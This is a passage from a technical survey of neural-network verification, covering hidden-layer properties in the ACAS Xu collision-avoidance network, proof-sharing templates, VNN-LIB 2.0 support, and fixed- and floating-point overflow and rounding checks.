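The Relusplitter benchmark gives some evidence of how much stability matters. Its rewritten networks have more unstable neurons than the originals, and the time limit for them is three times as long.

### An early search through hidden layers

Researchers were searching hidden layers well before VNN-LIB could describe them. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues took an image and asked whether the network would keep the same label throughout a region around the image's activations at a chosen layer. They worked layer by layer, choosing each region to cover everything the previous layer's region could produce.

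A region contains infinitely many points, so they searched it with a finite set of small steps, which they called manipulations. Each manipulation changes some activations by a fixed amount. Their program, built on the SMT solver Z3, explored the points that these steps could reach from the starting image. An exhaustive search was guaranteed to find any misclassified point among them.

Extending the check from those points to the whole region requires the further assumption that the manipulations are minimal, which roughly means that no step jumps over a pocket of misclassified points. Without this assumption, a point between two grid points could be misclassified even if every grid point has the right label. Bound propagation does not need the assumption because its ranges contain all the points in between.

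The early work tested the method on a small network that classifies points in the plane, and on classifiers for handwritten digits, small colour photographs, German traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet classifier was VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and still appears in the competition. On networks of that size, the search could vary only some of the dimensions, so it was exhaustive only for those. For the image classifiers, the published results are mostly adversarial examples, not proofs that a region is safe. The work showed that a search could use hidden layers in large networks, but it didn't prove that a network like VGG16 is safe throughout a full neighbourhood of an image.

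### Which verifiers accept declare-hidden

It was still unclear in late 2026 which verifiers accept declare-hidden. Developers can adopt version 2.0 of the standard without supporting hidden neurons, because the standard includes a command for reporting which features a verifier supports.

The 2026 competition doesn't show whether tools support the new command for referring to hidden neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of the version 2.0 benchmarks and reverted to version 1.0 when they didn't recognise something. Every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and version 1.0 can't refer to a hidden neuron, so none of those benchmarks can have depended on the new command. Another four benchmarks, with 50 questions each, existed only in version 2.0. Their names suggest that they test other additions, such as non-linear constraints, pairs of networks and several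 kinds of input at once.

α,β-CROWN got the highest possible score on the track that contained those four, so it can evidently read a good deal of the new language. PyRAT's developers say that they added support for multiple inputs, multiple networks and more complex properties. But none of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions constraints on hidden neurons. The descriptions are short, so this is only weak evidence that the tools lack the feature.

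The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* is meant to let users search for a verifier with the features they need. Its software installs each registered verifier, runs the command that reports its features and stores the result. Daggitt also planned for a team of students to offer to upgrade existing verifiers in 2026.

In the meantime, a user can test a verifier on the first query in this section, for which the correct answer is "unsatisfiable". A tool that silently ignored the assertion about n1 would return "satisfiable", because any point in the square meets the remaining assertions. An ignored assertion, like a loosened inequality, can produce false counterexamples but not false proofs. If the tool rejects the query, the older method of copying n1 to an extra output still works, provided someone checks that the edited network otherwise computes the same thing as the original.

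## Splitting a proof at a hidden layer: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues tried the two-step proof on a real controller, a network from ACAS Xu, which tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. VNN-LIB could not yet refer to hidden neurons. They modified a solver called Reluplex to accept constraints on these neurons. Researchers had already used Reluplex to check properties of ACAS Xu directly, so the two-step proofs could be compared with those earlier results.

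### The network

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems under development by the US Federal Aviation Administration, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, as an angle from the drone's heading
- the drone's speed
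- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

The agency was exploring an implementation that uses 45 networks. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of them, model 1_1, which has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. They had 384,221 inputs with known labels.

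Every input to the ACAS Xu network is a physical quantity, so engineers can write down the situations they care about, which they can't do with camera images. A proof can therefore cover a stated set of inputs A, and nobody has to monitor hidden neurons in flight. It is hard to find an internal property S that holds for every input in A and implies the right advisory.

### Finding patterns with a decision tree

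Gopinath and colleagues find candidates for S in data. They run the network on many inputs and record, for each one, which neurons in a chosen layer are on and whether the output is acceptable. Then they train a decision tree, which uses a series of yes/no tests to predict whether the output is acceptable. Each test checks whether a particular neuron is on.

They illustrate this with five inputs to the small network from earlier:

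| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

A path through the tree is pure if all the inputs that follow it get the same class. "h1 on, h2 off" is pure because both of its inputs get class 1. "h1 on, h2 on" is not, because (1, 0) gets class 1 and (4, 3) gets class 2. Gopinath and colleagues discard impure paths and rank the rest by support, the number of inputs that follow them. They then use the solver to check whether each remaining path implies the output property for every possible input.

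The solver is necessary because a path can be pure on the data and still be wrong on other inputs. If the tree split on h2 first, the path "h2 off" would be pure on these five inputs. But at (−1, 0) both h1 and h2 are off and both outputs are 0, so y1 does not exceed y2.

After a counterexample like this, the method strengthens the pattern by adding any other neurons in the layer that have the same state for every supporting input. Both inputs that support "h2 off" have h1 on, so the pattern becomes "h1 on, h2 off", which is a true layer property. If the proof still fails, the method fixes every neuron in the layer to its state for one supporting input. If that fails too, it drops the pattern.

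Gopinath and colleagues also describe a method that needs no tree. It starts with one input, fixes every neuron to its state for that input, and removes constraints as long as the proof still succeeds. From (1, −1), it can remove the constraints on n1 and n2, but not on h1 or h2, so it also arrives at "h1 on, h2 off". But every removal needs a call to the solver, whereas a pattern from a tree may need only one.

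### One convex region or many

The inputs that satisfy "h1 on, h2 off" form a simple shape because h1 and h2 are fed only by the inputs. Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern closed if it includes every neuron that feeds, directly or indirectly, into any neuron in it. They prove that a closed pattern describes a single convex region, meaning the straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it.

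The proof goes through the network layer by layer. If the on/off states of all earlier neurons are fixed, a neuron's incoming sum is a linear function of the inputs. The neuron is on when this sum is above zero and off when it is at most zero. Both conditions are linear inequalities, and any set defined by linear inequalities is convex.

The layer property "n1 on, n2 off" is not closed, because it leaves h1 and h2 free. Inputs can satisfy it in two ways:

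- with h1 on and h2 off, where x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0
- with h1 and h2 both on, where x1 − x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 0 and 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 > 0

Each of these regions is convex, and the layer property covers their union. The union is also convex in this case, but not in general. For example, the inputs (5, 3) and (−3, −3) both satisfy the pattern "n1 off", which implies that y1 is at most y2, but their midpoint (1, 0) does not, because n1 is 0.3 there.

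At layer 5 of the ACAS Xu network, 200 neurons feed into the pattern, so a single layer property could be a union of up to 2^200 convex regions. Layer properties therefore tend to cover more inputs than closed patterns. Closed patterns are easier to turn into statements about distances and angles, but many hold for only a few inputs.

### What the solver proved

Training the trees for all six layers took four and a half minutes. The pattern with the most support, for "clear of conflict" at layer 5, covered 109,417 inputs, more than a quarter of the data (an appendix table has 109,147, presumably a typo). Reluplex could not prove this pattern as it stood, but proved a strengthened version within five minutes.

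Gopinath and colleagues also took closed patterns from some of the inputs that satisfied the layer-5 pattern. They proved 3,600 of these, corresponding to 5,532 inputs, in an average of one minute each, or 60 hours in total if run one after another. A single layer property can therefore save a lot of proof time. However, they don't report how many inputs satisfy the strengthened pattern, so the five-minute proof may cover fewer than 109,417 inputs.

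They then used the layer-5 pattern to prove three properties, each requiring the network to output "clear of conflict" for every input in a region A. The original publication defined these properties incorrectly, so this report uses the definitions from the corrected version. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians.

- **Property 1:** the intruder is 36,000 to 60,760 away, at an angle of 0.7 to 3.14, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The drone's speed is 900 to 1,200 and the intruder's is 600 to 1,200.
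- **Property 2:** the intruder is again flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, but it may be on either side and only 12,000 away. The drone's speed can be as low as 100 and the intruder's as low as 0.
- **Property 3:** the intruder is more than 55,947 away, in any direction and with any heading. The drone's speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60.

| Property | Direct proof with Reluplex | Proof using the layer-5 pattern | Data points in A that satisfy the pattern |
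|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 31 minutes | 5 + 2 minutes | 195 of 195 |
| 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | longest parallel job 2 h 10 min | 5,276 of 7,618 |
| 3 | about 5 hours | longest parallel job 1 h 30 min | 256 of 441 |

Property 1 has a true two-step proof. Reluplex took five minutes to show that the strengthened pattern implies "clear of conflict", and two minutes to show that every input in A satisfies the pattern.

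The comparison for property 1 is reasonably fair, although the seven minutes don't include the time to find the pattern. Adding all four and a half minutes of training brings the total to about eleven and a half minutes, still well below 31. A proof of another property with the same conclusion could also reuse the five-minute half of this one.

### Where the two-step rule fell short

That proof could not be reused for properties 2 and 3. About 31% of the data points in property 2's region and 42% of those in property 3's did not satisfy the pattern, so A does not imply S for either property.

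Gopinath and colleagues divided each region instead. For the data points that satisfied the layer-5 pattern, they recorded the on/off state of every neuron up to layer 5 to get a list of closed patterns. For each closed pattern, they checked in parallel that the inputs in A with that pattern get "clear of conflict". This took an hour for property 2 and six minutes for property 3. To cover the rest of A, they computed a box of inputs inside each closed pattern's region and ran more parallel checks on the part of A outside the boxes.

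The result still covers all of A, but the layer property only helped to choose which closed patterns to check and is no longer a step in the proof. Gopinath and colleagues explain in a footnote that showing the covered inputs satisfy the layer-5 pattern would not have been enough, because the pattern implies the right advisory only after strengthening.

The table's times for properties 2 and 3 therefore compare the longest of many parallel jobs with one direct run, and Gopinath and colleagues report neither the number of jobs nor the total computing time. A fairer test would divide A into the same number of ordinary boxes, without looking at any hidden neuron, and run Reluplex on them in parallel. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the time saved came from the activation patterns and how much from running jobs in parallel. The proof of property 2 is still an achievement, since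 the direct run never finished.

The strengthened pattern fixes 48 of the 50 neurons in layer 5, so the proof that A implies S for property 1 shows that those 48 neurons are stable on A. This is a demanding condition, because a single unstable neuron among the 48 makes the two-step proof fail. Property 2 allows the intruder on either side and property 3 allows it anywhere, which may be why no single pattern covered them.

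All three properties also concern the advisory for which patterns were easiest to find. At layer 5, the best pattern for "strong right" had a support of 2,133 inputs, and the best for "weak left" had 120. The tree yielded 776 patterns for "weak left" with a total support of 3,742, or about five inputs each. An engineer who wanted to prove that the network orders a turn would have to use patterns that cover far fewer inputs.

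Gopinath and colleagues also used layer patterns to suggest requirements that nobody had written down. They took an input that satisfied a layer-2 pattern and asked which of its values were needed to keep the pattern true. They found that with the intruder 48,608 feet away, at an angle of −3.14 and with a relative heading of −2.83, neither aircraft's speed mattered to the "clear of conflict" advisory. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them. But the experts also reviewed regions from patterns that Reluplex had failed to prove in 12 hours, so their approval does not always have a proof behind it.

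### Prophecy

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turn the method into an automated tool that uses the verifier Marabou instead of Reluplex. Its rules can constrain neurons by activation thresholds, such as "n1 is at least 0.8", as well as by on/off states.

Prophecy also changes what a proof covers. It records the lowest and highest value of each network input and of each neuron in the layer across the training inputs that satisfy a rule. It then uses Marabou to check whether any input within all of these ranges gets a different label. If the proof fails or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes the layer's activations to those of a single training input and tries again. If that fails, it also fixes the network's inputs. The proof must then succeed because it covers only one input, whose label is already known.

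"Proved" can therefore mean very different things, depending on which attempt succeeded. Even if the first attempt succeeds, the theorem covers only inputs within the recorded ranges. A new input could satisfy the rule but fall outside those ranges, so anyone who relies on the proof has to check both.

The examples that Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman give have reached different stages:

| Rule | Status |
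|---|---|
| Digit 5, at a layer of 10 neurons | Proved within the recorded ranges, in 15 seconds |
| Digit 2, at a layer of 32 neurons | Proved against six of the nine other digits; timed out on 0, 1 and 3 |
| "Clear of conflict" in ACAS Xu, after the third ReLU layer | Commands for a proof, but no reported result |
| Accurate predictions of aerofoil noise | Commands for a proof, but no reported result |
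| Correct answers from the image-and-text model CLIP | Tested on held-out images only |

The full proof for digit 5 is less impressive than it looks, because its rule appears to apply to the output scores. The layer it uses is the last in the model and has one neuron for each digit. The rule requires the neuron for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other neuron, except the one for 9, to be below 1,779, which is nearly the same as requiring 5 to have the highest score. The rule for digit 2 uses a hidden layer, but its proof was only partial.

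The rule for the noise model was meant to identify inputs for which the prediction is within 0.192 of the true value. A verifier can't prove this because nobody knows the true value for every possible input. For the proof, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman replaced accuracy with a weaker property, that the prediction stays within a range based on the training outputs.

The CLIP experiment is the largest, with 263,168 activations recorded for each image. CLIP matches images with captions, and here it had to tell cars from trucks. A rule for "CLIP is correct" had no exceptions among the training images, but CLIP was correct on only 67% of the held-out images that satisfied it. The published percentages imply that CLIP was also correct on 67% of all held-out images (100 of 149), so the rule did no better than assuming that CLIP is always right. With so many neurons and only 348 training images,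 a decision tree can easily find a rule with no exceptions in the training data by chance.

### Reusing proofs at a hidden layer

A two-step proof saves the most work when many questions can share its second half. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, apply this idea to bound propagation. They store a template, which is a set of ranges for the neurons in one layer, together with a proof that any activations within those ranges lead to the right label. For each new question, the verifier propagates the input set to that layer. If the resulting ranges fit inside the template, the proof is finished.

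For example, the template "n1 from 0.1 to 100, n2 equal to 0" guarantees class 1 in the small network. For the square of inputs within 0.5 of (10, −3), interval propagation gives a range of 4.4 to 5.8 for n1 and exactly 0 for n2. These values fit inside the template, so the verifier can prove, without computing the outputs, that the whole square gets class 1. The square around (1.5, −1.5) fits the same template, although the two squares share no inputs.

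Fischer and colleagues used templates to check image classifiers against an attacker who can change every pixel in a small patch. A 2 × 2 patch has 729 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image, and each needs its own proof. They made a template by allowing small changes to every pixel and computing the resulting ranges of activations inside the network. In a five-layer digit classifier, a template built from changes of up to 0.1 per pixel contained the ranges for 61% of the patches at layer 1 and 83% at layer 5.

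They suggest two reasons why later layers match more often. The activations of similar images grow closer together as they pass through the network. The ranges also become looser from layer to layer, so the templates contain more.

Templates avoid the difficulty that arose with properties 2 and 3 of ACAS Xu. If a question doesn't fit any template, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual. With the kind of verifier that Fischer and colleagues use, the procedure proves everything the ordinary method would, though it may waste time.

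That risk depends on where the template is. If each of a network's L layers takes about the same time to analyse, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of the questions match it, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L)

Here c is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of the ordinary verification time. If a network has seven layers, half the questions match a template at layer 2, and c is zero, the speed-up is about 1.56. At layer 6, the speed-up is only about 1.17 even if every question matches, because only one layer is left to skip.

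Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tested how well this works across networks and training methods, with 750,000 questions per network. They began with the policy from earlier work, which always puts one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. With this policy, verification ran at between 0.86 and 1.91 times its speed without templates. The best results came from networks trained to be provably robust to patches. For networks trained in the ordinary way on small colour photographs, the templates matched none of the questions.

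Das and colleagues explain much of this variation through stable neurons. A neuron is unstable for a question if it can be either on or off, and any template that covers that question must allow both states. If different questions make different neurons unstable, a template that covers many questions must allow for all of those neurons, and it soon becomes too loose to prove anything. They measure this by the share of neurons that stay stable across most or all of the questions. A low share predicts that templates will fail, but a high share doesn't guarantee success. Some networks for colour photographs had many stable neurons in their early layers but still produced few matches, because the ranges themselves didn't line up.

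The FastCert tool tries 200 sample questions per image before deciding which layers, if any, should have templates. On one digit classifier, this raised the match rate from 0.5% to 88.7% and changed the speed-up factor from 0.91, a slowdown, to 1.17. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy, a modest gain for a method that has to be tuned to each network.

A verifier can also reuse results within a single proof, as NeuralSAT does with the on/off combinations it has ruled out. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver that stores both ruled-out combinations and linear facts it has proved, and applies them in other branches of the search. The solver finds these facts during the search, so nobody has to mine them from data beforehand.

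### Splitting at the edge of the network

A proof about the ACAS Xu network alone does not show that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed splitting the proof for a whole system between the network and the rest of the system, with assumptions connecting the parts. The main challenge, as in the two-step proof, is finding an intermediate statement that both halves can use.

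Here the intermediate statement is usually an input-output property of the network, so it doesn't involve hidden neurons. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses a specification language called Vehicle to connect the two halves of the proof. A neural network verifier proves that the network meets its specification. People use an interactive theorem prover, a program that helps them write proofs and checks them, to show that the specification makes the whole system safe. The paper identifies only one earlier attempt to verify such systems this way, which left the two proofs separate.

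## Keeping every activation within the range the hardware can store

Gopinath and colleagues needed decision trees to find an internal property that suited ACAS Xu, but sometimes such a property follows from the hardware. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so no stored activation or running sum should exceed the largest value those bits can hold. This property applies to every neuron, and it helps connect a proof about exact numbers with the program that runs on the chip.

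### Fixed-point and floating-point numbers

A fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by a scale that the designer chooses in advance. Eight bits can hold the integers from 0 to 255, or from −128 to 127 if they include negative numbers. With a scale of 1, a signed 8-bit activation can be at most 127. A scale of 1/16 gives finer steps but lowers the maximum to 7.9375. Quantisation, which converts a network's weights and activations to small integers like these, saves memory and computing time, usually with a minor loss of accuracy.

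A floating-point number has a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that sets the number's scale by fixing where the point goes. Single precision uses 32 bits and can store values up to about 3.4 × 10^38, while half precision uses 16 bits and can store values only up to 65,504. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size.

If a result is too large for a fixed-point format, the hardware may saturate (store the largest value available) or wrap around (drop the bits that don't fit). In signed 8-bit storage, 200 becomes 127 under saturation and −56 under wrap-around. Floating-point overflow normally produces infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), which usually spreads to everything computed from it.

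### A correct proof and the wrong class

The neurons n3 and n4, added earlier to show that inputs and outputs can't settle an internal property, also show what saturation can do. n3 is 50·h1 and n4 is 25·h1, and they cancel in the output because y1 = n1 − n2 + n3 − 2·n4. Suppose the chip stores hidden activations with a maximum of 127 and does everything else exactly. At the input (2, −2), a corner of the square around (1.5, −1.5), it computes:

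| Quantity | Exact arithmetic | Activations saturate at 127 |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | 2 | 2 |
| n2 | 0 | 0 |
| n3 | 200 | 127 |
| n4 | 100 | 100 |
| y1 | 2 | −71 |
| y2 | −2 | −2 |
| Predicted class | 1 | 2 |

The proof that the whole square gets class 1 is still correct for real-number arithmetic, but the chip computes a different function. On the chip, the class changes wherever x1 − x2 is above about 2.6, which is more than four-fifths of the square, including its centre.

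A range check on n3 would have found the problem, because a solver searching the square for an input that pushes n3 above 127 could return (2, −2). The problem is also easy to fix by halving n3's incoming weight to 25 and doubling its outgoing weight to 2. The exact function stays the same, but n3 now peaks at 100 and the chip predicts class 1.

The range check can be the first step in proving that an output property holds on the chip. If every value fits for every input in the square, the chip's results differ from the exact ones only by rounding. The second step is to show that the exact results satisfy the property by a margin larger than the rounding error.

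Designers often train quantised networks with the clipping already in place. Saturation is then part of the network's normal behaviour rather than a mistake, so the verifier should include the clipping in the network it analyses.

### The accumulator bound

Hardware adds up a neuron's incoming products one at a time in a register called the accumulator. The accumulator has to be wider than the numbers being multiplied, because the product of two 8-bit integers can already need 16 bits. It is typically 32 bits wide. *A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) cites earlier findings that 16-bit accumulators can double throughput on ordinary processors, and that 8-bit ones can make the computation more than four times as energy-efficient. But a narrower accumulator overflows more easily.

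A simple condition rules this out. A signed accumulator with P bits holds integers from −2^(P−1) to 2^(P−1) − 1. Let the neuron have integer weights w1 to wK, and let X be the largest absolute value that any input can take. The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so after any number of additions:

|running sum| ≤ |w1|·|x1| + … + |wK|·|xK| ≤ X·(|w1| + … + |wK|)

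The accumulator therefore cannot overflow if

X·(|w1| + … + |wK|) ≤ 2^(P−1) − 1

For inputs up to 255 and a 16-bit accumulator, the right-hand side is 32,767. Dividing by 255 gives about 128.5, so the absolute values of the weights may sum to at most 128. The formula that Colbert and his co-authors use gives 127, because they round 255 up to 256 to simplify the derivation. Their limit is slightly stricter than necessary but still safe.

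Checking the condition takes one pass over the weights. The result holds for every input the format can hold, so nobody has to specify a set of inputs or monitor the network in use. It also holds regardless of the order in which the hardware adds the products.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If inputs are never negative, positive and negative weights push the sum in opposite directions. If a neuron's positive weights sum to 128 and its negative weights sum to −128, every running sum stays between −32,640 and 32,640, even though the absolute values of the weights sum to 256.

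If the absolute values of a neuron's integer weights can total at most 128, a neuron that reads a 28 × 28 image must have at least 656 of its 784 weights equal to zero. Accumulator-aware quantisation (A2Q) enforces the limit during training. It represents each neuron's weights as a direction and a total size, caps the size, and rounds every weight towards zero so that rounding can't push the total over the cap.

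Colbert and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers and two networks that sharpen low-resolution images, with weights and activations of 5 to 8 bits. Most of these networks lost less than 1% of their performance with a 16-bit accumulator. Across the experiments, up to 92% of the weights became zero while the networks kept 99.2% of their floating-point accuracy. The method worked poorly on networks that had already finished training, so it doesn't help much with a network that someone else supplies.

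A designer can instead let the accumulator overflow and risk losing accuracy. On a one-layer digit classifier, Colbert and colleagues found that saturation reduced accuracy less than wrap-around, but A2Q was more accurate than either with very narrow accumulators. Saturation also makes the result depend on the order of addition. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, because the first sum saturates at 127, but 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. Wrap-around gives 100 in both orders because its errors cancel whenever the final sum is within range.

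Designers could instead measure how often overflow happens on sample data. *A2Q+* (2024), a successor to A2Q, argues that this approach requires knowing in advance what inputs will arrive, which is often unrealistic, and that it can introduce vulnerabilities.

A guarantee that the accumulator won't overflow doesn't ensure that stored activations stay in range. In the altered small network, the weights into y1 are 1, −1, 1 and −2, and their absolute values sum to 5. If stored activations are at most 127, no running sum can exceed 635, so an 11-bit accumulator is wide enough. But y1 still comes out as −71, because n3 saturated before it entered the sum. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) makes the same distinction. It deals with overflow in the activations as they pass from layer to layer, including wrap-around that changes their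 sign, whereas A2Q mainly targets the accumulator.

### Range checks before training

A range analysis can start before a network has any trained weights. *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) presented DEBAR, a tool that propagates ranges through a network's graph of operations without running the network. DEBAR warns when an operation might receive a value it can't handle, such as a divisor of zero.

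Because intervals don't capture how quantities depend on each other, DEBAR also records linear equations between them. For example, if a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 1 and 2, intervals alone give (a + b) + (a − b) a range of −1 to 3. The equations simplify it to 2a, which is between 0 and 2. To save time, DEBAR uses one range for each group of elements in a large array. The evaluation used 9 architectures with known bugs and 48 from a public TensorFlow collection. DEBAR was 93.0% accurate and took 12.1 seconds on average.

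*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced RANUM, a tool that extends the approach. On 63 real architectures with 79 known defects, RANUM found over 60% more of the true defects than DEBAR.

One example is a classifier with two inputs that computes two sums and passes them to a softmax operation. If all inputs, weights and constants are between −10 and 10, the sums are between −210 and 210. The softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and the next operation takes the logarithm of each share. For the input (10, −10) and one possible set of weights, the sums are 100.9 and −100.9, and the smaller share is about 10^−88. Single precision can't represent a positive number that small, so it stores 0, and the logarithm fails. A proof over the real numbers that both shares are always positive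 would be correct, but it wouldn't prevent this failure.

RANUM also suggests repairs, usually by clipping a value before it reaches the operation that fails. Clipping guarantees that the value stays in range, but the network's answer may still be wrong when the clip changes the value.

These results depend on the ranges the user supplies for both the weights and the inputs. For ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, Li and colleagues assume every weight is between −1 and 1, because the weights of well-trained copies typically are. After training, a verifier can use the actual weights instead of this assumption.

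### VNN-LIB's "real" type

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB requires users to specify a query's arithmetic by declaring its variables with either a type from the model format, such as float32 for single precision, or the special type "real". Roy and colleagues added "real" so that the standard wouldn't exclude the many existing verifiers that treat networks as functions of real numbers. By choosing it, the user explicitly permits an analysis that may be unsound for the program that runs. A query that uses "real" must use it for every variable.

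"Real" is still the right choice for a range check on fixed-point storage. Suppose a user declares n3 as a signed 8-bit integer and asserts that it is above 127. No signed 8-bit value is above 127, so the query is unsatisfiable for every network and proves nothing. If n3 is declared as "real", the same assertion tests whether the exact value goes out of range, which it does at (2, −2).

A proof that the exact values stay within the hardware's range also rules out overflow on the chip if it leaves a margin larger than the accumulated rounding error. Until the first overflow, the chip's values differ from the exact ones only by rounding, so with that margin a first overflow can't occur. Floating-point additions require this margin, but integer additions don't because they involve no rounding.

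### Bounding rounding as well as range

Murray turned this kind of argument into a certifier for floating-point networks. Working forward one layer at a time, it tracks a bound r on the length of the vector of exact activations and a bound D on how far rounding may have shifted that vector. It checks each layer for overflow using r + D from the previous layer. Once the check passes, standard rounding-error formulas apply and give D for the current layer.

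For example, all inputs within a straight-line distance of 0.5 from (1.5, −1.5) have length at most 2.62. The first layer can stretch a vector by a factor of at most √2, so r is about 3.71. n3's incoming weights are 50 and 0, so its incoming sum is at most about 185 plus a small allowance for rounding, far below the half-precision limit of 65,504.

The networks that Murray tested passed the overflow checks comfortably in single and double precision. Rounding was more expensive. To certify an image, the margin must also exceed the possible rounding error in the outputs, so fewer images qualify:

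| Classifier, in single precision | Certified by real arithmetic | Certified with rounding included |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% |

Measuring some activations in double precision before deployment raised the second classifier's figure to 32.95%. In half precision, the certifier certified no images. It also certified none at the usual distances for the networks that Murray had tampered with, which was correct for the images with known counterexamples.

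Verifiers for quantised networks can reason about individual bits. As *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) explains, rounding turns a ReLU's sloping line into a staircase with a huge number of flat steps, which makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. Earlier tools therefore translated the network's integer operations into logic for SAT or SMT solvers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, used integer linear programming instead. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021), in *QNNVerifier*, analysed the code that implements a network, taking the hardware's precision into account. Their tool speeds up the proof partly by using interval analysis to establish facts about the program.

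Ordinary software verifiers already model computer arithmetic, so the simplest approach would be to run one on the network's code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading verifiers on 912 programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

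One of the small programs computes SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. But in single precision, raising the input from 15 to 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994, even though no value is anywhere near overflow.

### What a range proof assumes and leaves open

A range proof usually holds only for an assumed set of inputs. For example, n3 is at most 200 on the square but reaches 650 at (10, −3), which is outside it. The accumulator bound avoids this assumption by using the largest input the format can hold, though it still relies on the hardware using that format.

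A floating-point proof also has to account for the order of operations. Murray's rounding bounds hold for any order of addition within a neuron, but many verifiers follow only one order. Szász and colleagues built a network with a backdoor that responds to the order of operations. On the same graphics processor and software library, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. They conclude that bound propagation can be sound for the deployed network if it follows the exact order, precision and rounding rules of a deterministic system. Integer addition without overflow gives the same result in any order, which is a good reason to prefer it where a proof matters.

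The proof also depends on assumptions about the compiler and software library. Murray's theorems assume that the software rounds to the nearest representable number and keeps very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. TensorFlow's single-precision code replaces them with zero, so Murray ran the networks with different software. The theorems also require activation functions that add no rounding error, which allows ReLU but excludes common smooth functions such as the sigmoid. A compiler that merges or rearranges layers may store values that the proof doesn't cover.

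Even when every activation stays in range, rounding can make a network's outputs differ from those its weights define. If we multiply the incoming weights of n3 and n4 by 100 and run the network in half precision, then at (2, −2) n3 is 20,000 and n4 is 10,000, so both fit. But neighbouring half-precision numbers near 20,000 are 16 apart. If the chip adds n1 to n3 first, it rounds the exact sum of 20,002 to 20,000, and y1 comes out as 0. Combining n3 and n4 first gives the correct value, 2.

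A network can also compute every value exactly and still be wrong. Swapping the formulas for y1 and y2 in the original small network swaps the two classes but leaves every hidden activation unchanged, so the new network passes the same range checks on its hidden neurons as the old one.

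## Activation patterns as the specification: handwritten digits and small images

Geng and colleagues argue that an activation pattern can separate right answers from wrong ones, which a range check can't do. Nobody can define a handwritten 1 in terms of pixels, so they proposed using the network's own activations as the definition. An image counts as a 1 if it produces the on/off states typical of the 1s in the training data.

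### Why balls around training images miss new images

Their main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. The usual specification for such a network is local robustness at known images. Researchers call the set of inputs within ε of an image a ball, although it is a box under this measure of distance.

The largest ball in the 2021 verification competition had ε = 0.05, according to Geng and colleagues. They measured the distance between every two MNIST images with the same label, and even the closest pairs were much farther apart than that. For one test image of a 1, the nearest training image was 0.5294 away, so some pixel differed by 135 of the 255 grey levels. But changing that training image by only 0.2 made the network classify it as an 8. A ball around the training image large enough to include the test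 image would therefore also include an image that the network misclassifies.

The distance depends only on the pixel that changes most, so shifting a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can put two copies of the same digit almost 1 apart. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), Geng, Wang and colleagues later tried balls with ε = 0.2 and found that they contained no MNIST test images.

### Mining a pattern from training images

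To find a pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues run the network on every training image with that label and count how often each hidden neuron is on. They choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99. A neuron goes on the "on" list if it is on for at least that fraction of the images, and on the "off" list if it is off for at least that fraction. The pattern leaves all other neurons unconstrained. δ has to be above 0.5, or a neuron could be on both lists. The neurons can come from any hidden layer, whereas the decision trees used for ACAS Xu gave patterns in a single layer.

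Suppose the training data had only five images of a digit and the network had four hidden neurons:

| Image | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | on | on |
| 2 | on | off | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | off | off | off |
| 5 | on | on | on | on |

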